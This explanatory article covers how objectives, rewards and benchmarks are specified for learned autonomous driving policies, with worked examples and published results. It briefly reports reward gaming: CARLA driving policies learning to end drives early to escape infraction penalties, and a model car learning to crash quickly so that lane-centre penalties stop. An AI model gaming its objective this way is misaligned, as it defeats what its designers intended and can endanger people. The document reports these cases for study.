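# Specifying objectives for learned autonomous driving policies

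## What is a driving policy, and what does an objective tell it?

A driving policy is a function that maps what a car observes to an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network, and training sets its weights using recorded driving, practice in simulation, or both. The idea is older than modern deep learning. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) traces it to ALVINN, a three-layer network that followed a road using front-camera images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, laser and radar returns, the car's own motion, maps, route commands and written instructions as possible inputs to current systems. The output may be steering and throttle, or a short planned path.

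Training needs some standard of good driving, commonly either a target trajectory or an objective. A target trajectory is the path and speeds that a particular driver recorded or a program calculated, and the policy learns to reproduce it. An objective is any statement of which drives are better than others, such as a number for each drive, a ranking of rules, or a score learned from people.

Suppose a car on a two-lane road approaches a van parked in its lane. The car can wait until the way past is clear, pass slowly, or pass fast. A target trajectory specifies only one of these options, while an objective ranks all three.

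### One time step

Simulators divide driving into short steps. Waymax, a simulator from the driverless-taxi company Waymo (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), defines a state that holds the position, heading, velocity and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights, and the lane and road boundaries. The policy receives only an observation, which by default describes the other vehicles relative to its own car and includes only a sample of the points in the road map. On a real street, the difference between state and observation can be fatal, because a van may hide a person who is about to step out. Researchers call a problem partially observable when the policy doesn't receive the full state.

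The action can be just two numbers, an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car's path bends). Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the policy outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared with no curvature. A tenth of a second later, the car has moved 99 centimetres and slowed to 9.8 metres per second. The simulator combines this with the movement of everyone else on the road to produce the next state, the policy receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

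Zhu and Zhao call this arrangement by its textbook name, a Markov decision process. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, possibly with some chance involved. The state therefore has to include speeds as well as positions. The policy may also involve chance, giving a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice.

Many policies output a plan several seconds long instead of a single action. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, the policy (there called a planner) returns a sequence of future positions and headings, and a separate controller converts these into vehicle motion. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan's standard controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. A new plan then replaces the rest, so a policy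 can start to pass the van and still change course.

### Reward, return and performance

A trajectory, in the sense used for training, is the sequence of states and actions over a stretch of driving: τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definitions that build on it. The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number for one step, and it depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. The return G adds up the rewards of the whole trajectory:

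G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The performance of a policy π is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. The expectation is an average over the situations in which a drive may start and over everything random that happens afterwards. A policy with a higher J is better according to that reward.

The van example shows the difference between G and J. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second the car takes to reach clear road 30 metres ahead, and 1,000 for a collision. If we ignore the time it takes to change speed, a slow pass at 5 metres per second takes six seconds, a fast pass at 10 metres per second takes three, and waiting six seconds before passing slowly takes twelve. If there is no collision, the returns are −6 for the slow pass, −3 for the fast pass and −12 for waiting, so the fast pass scores highest.

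Now suppose that someone may step out from behind the van, so that one slow pass in 1,000 and one fast pass in 100 ends in a collision, while waiting removes the danger. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the expected return of the slow pass falls by 1, to −7, and that of the fast pass falls by 10, to −13. Waiting stays at −12, so the order from best to worst is now slow, wait, fast. With a penalty of 10,000, waiting would come first. Choosing such figures is itself difficult.

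Nobody can observe J directly. Knox and colleagues note that the average of G over many drives estimates J, but rare events make this estimate unreliable. About nine times out of ten, a hundred slow passes would include no collision, and the tester would then estimate J as −6.

Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying each by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A lower γ makes the policy favor near-term rewards more strongly. Control engineers usually write costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They would give the three options costs of 7, 12 and 13 and look for the smallest, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

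### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions or trajectories of a human or expert driver. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs an observation with what the driver did next. Training feeds the observations to the network, measures the mismatch between its outputs and the recorded ones (often as a squared difference), and adjusts the weights to reduce the average mismatch. If the recorded driver passed the van slowly, training treats the slow pass as the correct answer for that example. The calculation uses no reward, and the policy does not have to drive during training.

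Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, without a recorded answer. The policy drives, usually in simulation, and collects a reward at each step. Training then makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. Over many encounters with the van, the policy will sometimes wait and sometimes pass at different speeds, and training gradually favours whichever option earns the highest average return. This takes a lot of practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) refers to millions of interactions with the simulated environment.

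Developers often combine the two. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage practice in which the policy first gains basic competence through imitation and is then refined. The second stage may use a reward, or pairs of trajectories in which the better one is marked. Marking a slow pass as better than a fast one specifies a small part of an objective without assigning a number to either.

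### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a predicted trajectory with a recording. The usual measure is average displacement error, the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the same moment, averaged over several moments. If the recording shows the slow pass and the test checks positions after one, two, three and four seconds, a policy that waits is 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres behind the recorded car. A policy that passes fast is ahead by the same distances, so both have an average error of 12.5 metres.

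| Option | Time to clear road | Chance of collision | Expected return J | Average distance from recorded slow pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then pass | 12 s | none | −12 | 12.5 m |
| Pass slowly | 6 s | 1 in 1,000 | −7 | 0 m |
| Pass fast | 3 s | 1 in 100 | −13 | 12.5 m |

The last column picks out the recorded option and leaves the other two level. The column for J separates all three.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, and each step starts where its earlier actions left the car. If it steers ten centimetres too close to the van, the next step starts from that position, whereas an open-loop test returns to the recorded position every time. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight lane-centring error that builds up until the car leaves the road.

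Closed-loop tests also differ in how the other road users behave. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) offers non-reactive and reactive tests in nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In the non-reactive tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so an oncoming car keeps coming even if the policy has put its own car in the way. In the reactive tests, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, because their behaviour is hard to model. A later benchmark, *nuPlan-R* (2025), replaces the formula with learned models of road users.

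nuPlan's closed-loop score is itself an objective. It starts from a weighted average of four things: keeping enough time to a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies this average by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in an oncoming lane and failing to make progress. Each factor is 1 if all is well and can drop to 0. The factor for oncoming lanes matters at the van, since going round it may mean crossing the centre line, and enough of that can halve the score or wipe it out.

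A policy can do well in an open-loop test and badly in a closed-loop test. Dauner and colleagues trained a simple network that predicts the car's path from its recent motion and the centre line of its route. It scored 86 out of 100 in nuPlan's open-loop test and 54 in the reactive closed-loop test. When the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula, controlled the car instead, the scores were 38 and 77. In one scene, the formula took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. The network predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors added up and it drove off the road.

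### Waymax, CARLA and the driving score

Waymax, like nuPlan, starts from recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the first second sets up the simulation. Waymax supplies positions and outlines instead of camera images, and it runs entirely on the chips used to train neural networks, which makes it fast enough for large-scale reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues separately measure collisions, leaving the road, leaving the route, progress, physically impossible movements and distance from the recording. Anyone who wants a single ranking of drives has to decide how to combine these measurements.

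CARLA is a simulator of another kind. It renders a virtual town as a car's sensors would capture it, and its public leaderboard sends policies along set routes through situations such as merges, roundabouts and encounters with emergency vehicles. For each route, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define a driving score as route completion (a percentage) multiplied by an infraction penalty P:

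P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for how serious that type is: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic can also add as much as 0.4 for each quarter of the route the car completes.

Suppose the van is 40% of the way along a route. A car that passes it and finishes without an infraction scores 100, even if it waits briefly first, provided it keeps up with traffic overall. A car that passes fast, hits an oncoming vehicle and still finishes has its score multiplied by a penalty of 1/1.7, which gives about 59. A car that stops behind the van and never moves again scores 40, because the leaderboard ends the route after 180 seconds without action.

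Until March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, 0.6 in the case of a collision with a vehicle. A car with one such collision at the halfway point had 30 points. If it then finished the route but hit two more vehicles, it ended with 21.6. CARLA's organisers changed the penalty after finding that entrants had learned to end their drives early for this reason. The same two drives now score about 29 and 32, so the car gets a higher score by finishing.

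Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that many recent papers use, still uses the older form, so a driving score means little unless the version is stated. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published Bench2Drive scores with open-loop results for the same methods. Among seven methods, the one with the smallest displacement error, or distance from the recorded path, had the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM scores predicted the closed-loop ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, even though NAVSIM never lets the policy react to the results of its own driving. It plays a single four-second plan forward against recorded traffic and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Eight methods is a small sample, and their figures come from several different papers.

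## Why not train the car to follow one best trajectory?

Recorded trajectories are easy to collect, because any car that logs its position produces them and nobody has to write down what made a drive good. They also give the network feedback at every moment. A policy that plans eight seconds ahead at half-second intervals has sixteen positions to compare with the recording, whereas a collision penalty gives no signal on the 999 in 1,000 slow passes that end without a collision.

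Training a policy by imitation can take far less computation than training it with a reward. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for camera-based planners, reports that the imitation network TransFuser trains in one day on one graphics processor. *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, includes a policy that learned from a reward alone. Training that policy took about 21 hours on 96 processors and up to 52 billion simulated steps, or more than 300 years of driving.

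Recordings also contain habits that nobody has put into a formula. In NAVSIM's tests, every network with camera input scored at least 99.8 out of 100 for comfort, which the researchers attributed to imitation of smooth human driving.

A planned trajectory is also easy to check before the car drives it. PDM-Closed, a planner that Dauner and colleagues built on the Intelligent Driver Model, combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 proposals. It simulates four seconds of each, scores the results and picks the best. If that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. These checks helped PDM-Closed score 92 in the reactive closed-loop test, where the Intelligent Driver Model alone scored 77. But checking a plan requires a definition of a bad path, which is already an objective. The checks also work equally well on plans from a policy trained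 without imitation.

### When two good answers average to a bad one

Suppose a box has fallen in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers in the training data pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. The scenes look alike, so the network has to give one answer for all of them. If y is the predicted sideways position beside the box, with left as positive, the average squared error is:

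½(y − 1.5)² + ½(y + 1.5)² = y² + 2.25

The error is smallest at y = 0, which takes the car straight into the box. It is 2.25 there and 4.5 for either of the paths that people drove. More data or a larger network would not help, because the prediction with the least squared error is always the mean. If 60% of the drivers go left, the mean moves only 0.3 metres to the left and the car still hits the box.

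Absolute error is a little better. With an even split, every position between the two paths has the same average error of 1.5 metres, so training neither favours nor discourages hitting the box. With a 60–40 split, the error is lowest on the majority's path. Averaging speeds can also produce bad driving. If half the drivers stop at a junction and half cross it at 10 metres per second, a car that follows the mean enters at 5.

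*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which people had rated paths that stayed in the lane and paths that changed lane, and the network predicted a fast path between the two. Averaging would produce this kind of error, though it may not have caused this one.

### Choosing among candidates

The usual solution is to let the network output several paths. Winner-takes-all training compares every candidate path with the recorded one and adjusts only the closest. One candidate can then learn to pass to the left of the box and another to the right, each with no error on its own half of the data. Other networks output a probability for each possible path, or generate varied paths by refining random noise. Any of these methods can avoid the averaging problem.

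The car still has to drive one of the candidates. If it takes the most probable one, it does what most drivers did, even if most of them passed cyclists too closely. Recordings also contain few drives that ended badly, so a network has little data to learn from about how bad a candidate is.

Developers therefore add a scorer to choose among candidate trajectories. The winner of a 2024 NAVSIM competition, which drew 463 entries from 143 teams, extended TransFuser to sample many trajectories, predict safety, progress and comfort scores for each, and weigh these together with similarity to human driving. On a later leaderboard it scored 91.3 out of 100, against 83.9 for TransFuser. DriveZero generates 64 candidates and drives the one with the highest predicted score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), whose subtitle begins "Scoring is All You Need", had the highest closed-loop driving score of the eight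 methods that Wang and colleagues compared.

The scorer learns to predict values that come from a written formula. This kind of system uses trajectories to propose paths and an objective to choose between them, so someone still has to define good driving.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar places

Copying human drivers has a weakness even where only one path is good. The policy learns from positions where human drivers put the car. If the recorded cars never stray more than 20 centimetres from the lane centre and the policy drifts to 30, it has no example of what to do there. Its next output is less reliable, and the drift can grow.

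A worst case shows how fast errors can add up. Suppose the policy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in familiar situations. A 15-second drive has 150 steps, so a policy that recovered at once from every mistake would make 0.15 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 11, and doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples it. Both DriveZero and the nuPlan study cite a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell on this build-up of errors.

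Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving policies on camera images from positions off the human driver's path. They reconstructed recorded streets in three dimensions and rendered what the cameras would have captured up to two metres to the side. A camera-only version of TransFuser scored 61.0 out of 100 on images rendered from the original positions and 44.2 on those from the shifted positions. It recognised roads and vehicles almost equally well in both, so poor image quality does not explain the drop.

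Some of the drop is probably due to harder starting positions. PDM-Closed does not imitate a driver and receives exact positions, yet its score for staying on the road also fell from the shifted starts, by about as much as the imitator's. The score for keeping a safe time to collision fell much more for the imitator, from 95.1 to 75.6, than for PDM-Closed, from 93.5 to 86.6.

One remedy is to train on recoveries, which requires the right path from positions where no human drove. *DriveZero* used its reward-trained policy to supply these paths. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the training data raised its score on shifted positions from 60.8 to 69.1, while its score on the original positions fell from 84.1 to 82.3.

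### The 2023 nuPlan study and what followed

Dauner and colleagues measured the gap between how well planners predict a driver and how well they drive. They built a training set of about 177,000 scenes and tested planners on 1,118 others, using up to 100 from each of 14 types of situation. The open-loop score covers position and heading over eight seconds, and each closed-loop drive lasts 15 seconds.

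| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | imitation | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | formula with 15 proposals | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
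| Human recording, replayed | none | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Among the three imitation networks, the one that predicted the human driver least accurately drove best. The gap between prediction and driving is even clearer in PDM-Hybrid, whose learned correction changes only the part of each plan beyond two seconds. nuPlan's controller never uses that part, so the correction doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving. When the researchers applied the correction to the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. An earlier version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of all three scores.

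Another experiment gave a simple network two seconds of the car's past motion, without the centre line of its route. The network's open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its reactive closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. A likely reason is that the network learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, which works better when a human produced the past motion than when the network did.

Even replaying the human's recorded drive scored only 80 in reactive traffic. The researchers attribute this partly to the controller, which sometimes drifts from the path it should follow. The recorded path also suited the traffic at the time of the recording, and reactive vehicles may be in different positions.

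The study found that a formula more than twenty years old drove better than every learned planner it tested, but that result is now out of date. *DriveZero* compares newer methods on the same 1,118 scenes with reactive traffic. Two recent imitation planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, score about 83, still well below PDM-Closed at 92.1. Policies trained by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations score higher than PDM-Closed: CaRL scores 93.1, Gigaflow (which strays metres from the human recording yet seldom collides) 93.8, and DriveZero's own policy 94.3. On a harder set of 272 scenes, PDM-Closed drops to 75.2 and DriveZero's policy scores 89.2. Some terms in DriveZero's reward, such as comfort and time to collision, also appear in nuPlan's score, which probably helps its policy score well.

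### Scoring what the plan would do

A benchmark can also ask what would happen if the car drove the plan, whatever the human did. NAVSIM does this with its four-second plans and combines the results into the PDM score, which takes its name from the PDM planners:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
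- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely make.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 1 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would always have more than a set time before a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.

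In the box example, a car that passes on either side, makes 90% of the possible progress and does nothing else wrong scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96. A car that waits behind the box and makes no progress scores 7/12, or 0.58. The averaged path hits a static object, so it can't score more than 0.5. These scores don't depend on which way the recorded driver went.

Most recorded driving is easy, so the choice of scenes matters as much as the scoring formula. Across the full set of recordings, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79, and human drivers scored 91. *NAVSIM* removed the scenes in which this policy did well, along with those in which the human's path scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, the policy scored 22 and human drivers scored 95.

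Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found almost no relation between displacement error and nuPlan's closed-loop score. A PDM-type score had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score. This rose to 0.89 when they added a second stage, which used images rendered from shifted positions and gave more weight to positions close to where the first plan ended. These correlations measure agreement with a simulator, and the researchers make no claim about real roads.

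One exception is SafeDrive, which had the best collision score and the third-best PDM score of the eight methods Wang and colleagues compared, but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. They blame excessive caution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two of the methods that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking had made less progress than it did in NAVSIM.

The second version of NAVSIM, which includes the shifted positions, adds driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a further comfort test to the score. It also drops a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, so crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle may not lower the score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real faults, since human driving is not always safe. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that the policy still can't revise its plan.

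### Several rated answers for one scene

The PDM score depends on knowing where everything is and how it will move, which Xu and colleagues at Waymo argue is impractical for something like a flock of birds. They add that leaving the road can be the right response in an emergency, although the formula gives it zero. Their dataset has 4,021 20-second scenes of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, and they asked people to judge the possible trajectories.

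For each critical moment, a model generated up to 64 paths. After automatic filtering, raters picked three different paths, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if faults combined. A path needed at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

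A new prediction earns points by being close to a rated path:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here, s is the path's rating. The prediction's sideways and lengthways distances from the path are each divided by a permitted limit, and d is the larger ratio. At 11 metres per second or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At walking pace, the limits are half as large. The score is the average of the best results among the three rated paths at each of these two times, and any average below 4 is raised to 4.

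Suppose the raters give 10 to passing the box on either side, so following either path scores 10. The car travels at 11 metres per second, reaches the box after three seconds and is back in the lane centre after five. The path into the box is 1.5 metres from both rated paths at three seconds, which scores 3.2, and matches them at five, which scores 10. Its average is 6.6, which is more than a path needs to count as safe, because the formula doesn't check for collisions. Rating several paths removes the reward for averaging them, but the score still depends on closeness to a good path, which is only a rough measure of whether a path is good.

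Displacement error and rater score were only loosely related across 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard. One of the entries with the smallest displacement errors had a lower rater score than most. Two entries used reinforcement learning with different rewards. Poutine used the rater score as its reward, which is a simple way to base an objective on human judgement, and reached a rater score of 7.99. AutoVLA used displacement error and reached 7.56. The two also differed in their training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

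### Learning beyond human demonstrations

*DriveZero* uses an objective and trajectory targets in turn. It begins with a teacher policy that receives exact positions and practises in simulated scenes. Human recordings supply only the scenes and the destinations. At each step the teacher receives the reward:

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

The term h is the penalty for a collision or for leaving the road. It is 1 for a collision, while for leaving the road it starts from 2 and depends on speed. Either event ends the drive and sets d to 1; otherwise d is 0. The term g is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six q terms, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, the centre line, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a good result on one cannot make up for a very bad result on another. A drive lasts at most 110 steps, so perfect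 driving adds no more than 1 in total.

A second network, which receives only camera images and the car's own motion, then learns to copy the teacher's trajectories. The finished system does learn from target trajectories, but those targets come from an objective. Developers can therefore get a new target for the same scene by giving the teacher a different destination, whereas a recording contains only the path the human took.

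On NAVSIM the camera network scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with the extra simulated scenes. Almost all the points the human drivers lost were for progress, where they scored 87.5. They had perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, partly because the filter had removed the scenes where their paths scored badly. The camera network scored higher for progress, at 93.1, but 99.0 for collisions, which means at least one plan in 100 caused a collision. DriveZero also did well in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, where the version with extra scenes scored 46.6, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier method.

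The variety of the trajectories mattered more than their source, though the differences were small. A smaller version of the network scored 93.9 with human trajectories and 93.6 with the teacher's. It scored 94.4 when the developers added alternative destinations. Three training runs of TransFuser that differed only in their random starting point scored between 83.3 and 84.4, so repeated runs are needed to confirm a gain of half a point.

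The teacher's reward has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, a policy that received the state of the traffic lights still ran red ones at a rate of 3.9%, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the signal. Adding red lights to the training objective cut this to 2.0%. It also lowered all six of the policy's nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan's scoring doesn't take red lights into account. Unlike human recordings, which already include stops at red lights, a written reward covers them only if the designer remembers to add them.

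## How does a network learn to keep its lane and control its speed?

A car can control its speed without learning anything. The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that drove better than every learned planner in the 2023 nuPlan study, needs only the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets the acceleration to

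a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²], with d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the actual gap, d the desired gap and Δv the closing speed. Treiber and colleagues set v₀ to 120 km/h, the gap in standing traffic s₀ to 2 m, the following time T to 1.6 s, the maximum acceleration a to 0.73 m/s² and the comfortable braking b to 1.67 m/s².

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, 50 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15. The desired gap is 2 + 32 + 45 = 79 metres. The car's acceleration is 0.73 × (1 − 0.13 − 2.51) = −1.2 metres per second squared, so it brakes moderately. If the vehicle ahead were also travelling at 20, the desired gap would be 34 metres and the car would accelerate gently, at 0.3 metres per second squared.

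The formula also makes a car brake late for distant obstacles and hard for near ones. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs steady braking of 1 m/s² to stop within 200 metres, and 2 m/s² to stop within 100 metres. For a stationary vehicle at those distances, the formula gives braking of 0.2 m/s² and 2.7 m/s². The formula also slows a car that is above its desired speed, v₀, on an empty road. If v₀ is set to a posted limit of 50 km/h, a car travelling at 60 km/h brakes at 0.8 m/s².

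The formula doesn't determine steering, so a car that uses it needs a separate rule for staying in its lane. A learned policy replaces the formula and the rule with a single network.

### What the network observes and controls

The designer first decides which inputs the policy receives. *MTA-RL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve numbers. A separate network estimates nine of them from cameras and a laser scanner. These are the car's distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane, the distances to the vehicle ahead and to the next traffic light, stop sign and pedestrian, and three yes-or-no warnings (red light, stop sign, imminent collision). The other three are the car's speed and its last two commands.

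This list omits the speed of the vehicle ahead. In the example above, a 50-metre gap led to braking in one case and acceleration in the other, depending on how fast it was closing. A policy that receives only the gap can't distinguish these cases until the collision warning comes on.

Camera images contain more information, but the network has to learn which parts matter. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) give their network a front-camera image of 120 by 80 pixels (28,800 colour values) and five measurements of the car's motion and controls. The network keeps a running summary of its inputs, so it can infer movement from successive images.

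With images alone, the policy completed 17% of its drives. Li and colleagues then trained the network to predict the distances to the lane edges and the positions and speeds of up to three nearby vehicles, using correct answers from the simulator. This raised the success rate to 33%, and adding the five measurements raised it to 49%, the best result.

In this system, the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for the accelerator or brake. During training, these commands are usually partly random, so that the policy tries slightly different actions and can learn by trial and error. For steering, the policy might output a mean of 0 (straight ahead) and a spread of 0.1, and the car then steers by a value drawn at random around that mean.

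### A reward with four terms

Li and colleagues train in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and add up four terms at each step. Suppose a step lasts a tenth of a second and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 35 centimetres from the centre of a 3.5-metre-wide lane.

| Term | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 × metres gained along the lane | 1.5 |
| Speed | 0.1 × 54/80 | 0.0675 |
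| Lane centre | −1.0 × 0.35/3.5 | −0.1 |
| Ending | bonus for finishing, −40 for a crash or leaving the road | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4675 |

The progress term gives the car one point for each metre it moves along its lane in the right direction. The lane-centre penalty is small by comparison, since even a car on the lane edge would lose only half a point per step. The penalty applies even when the car is stationary, which matters if nothing else in the reward favours driving on. The model vehicle in *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned to crash as quickly as possible, because crashing ended the penalties for being off-centre. It stopped doing this after its developers added a speed reward.

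MetaDrive has its own lane-centre term, which is off by default. It multiplies the progress reward by a factor that falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the edge. According to a code comment in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a vehicle without this term can learn to overtake but fails to stay in its lane. In the example, the factor would be 0.8 and would reduce the car's reward by 0.3 points, three times Li and colleagues' penalty. A stationary car would lose nothing because it earns no progress reward.

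The penalty for a crash equals the reward for about 38 metres of driving. A crash also ends the drive, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route. MetaDrive's default penalty is 5, which is worth less than five metres of driving.

The speed term rises steadily with speed up to 80 km/h, the vehicle's maximum in the simulator. Li and colleagues describe it as a reward for "maintaining an appropriate speed", but *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced the same formula, describes its purpose as getting the car to drive fast. Neither the reward nor the five measurements include a posted speed limit, so on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the term gives 0.0625 per step at the limit and 0.1 at 80 km/h.

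Over a whole route, the speed term adds almost nothing new, because speed multiplied by time is distance. A car that covers 300 metres at 10 metres per second collects 0.045 in each of 300 steps, or 13.5 in total. At 20 metres per second it collects 0.09 in each of 150 steps, again 13.5 in total. The progress term gives 300 in both cases.

Discounting favours the faster drive, so the incentive to speed would remain even if the designer deleted the speed term. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997 per step, the progress and speed terms together are worth about 207 at the lower speed and 253 at the higher speed of 72 km/h.

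Chen and colleagues use a speed term with a peak:

0.65 × (1 − |v − v_des|/v_max) − 0.7 × max(0, v − v_max)/v_max

The first part of the speed term is largest at a desired speed v_des and can't fall below zero. The second part is a further penalty for exceeding a maximum speed v_max. If both speeds are set to 50 km/h, the term is 0.52 at 40 km/h, 0.65 at 50 km/h and 0.38 at 60 km/h. The term reflects the posted speed limit only if the designer sets v_max to that limit.

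Designers set these weights largely by trial rather than deriving them from a theory of driving. In their survey, Zhu and Zhao found that designers choose observations, actions and rewards this way, and that changing them can produce substantially different driving.

### Did the action do better than expected?

The reward for one step is a poor guide to whether an action was good. A car that has begun to steer towards the kerb may still receive 1.47 points, the same as a car that has begun to steer back to the centre, and their rewards differ only in later steps.

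Many methods therefore train a second network, called the critic, to predict the return from the present state onwards. If V(s) is this prediction, r the reward for the step and γ the discount factor, then

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

measures how much better or worse things turned out than the critic predicted. Suppose the critic predicts 50 before the step, and γ is 0.99. If the car steers back to the centre and the next prediction is also 50, then δ = 1.47 + 49.5 − 50, or +0.97. If it steers towards the kerb and the next prediction is 48, δ is −1.01. The reward was the same, but one action now counts as good and the other as bad.

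This works only as well as the critic predicts, and early in training it predicts badly. A common remedy also takes later steps into account:

A = δ₁ + (γλ)δ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

The result, A, estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If λ is 0, the estimate uses one step and relies heavily on the critic, while a λ of 1 makes it rely on the rewards that followed, which vary a lot because they also depend on every later action. λ is typically set to 0.95, so with γ at 0.99, a surprise ten steps later counts for 54% as much as an immediate one.

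The critic learns at the same time as the policy. Training compares its predictions with the returns that followed and reduces the squared error.

### The clipped update of PPO

The simplest way to use advantages is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It is hard to decide how much to change the policy, because the advantages come from drives by the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy diverges from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) notes that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy so much that its performance collapses.

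Their method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, limits the gain from moving too far. For each recorded action, let ρ be the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training then maximises

L = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ε is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

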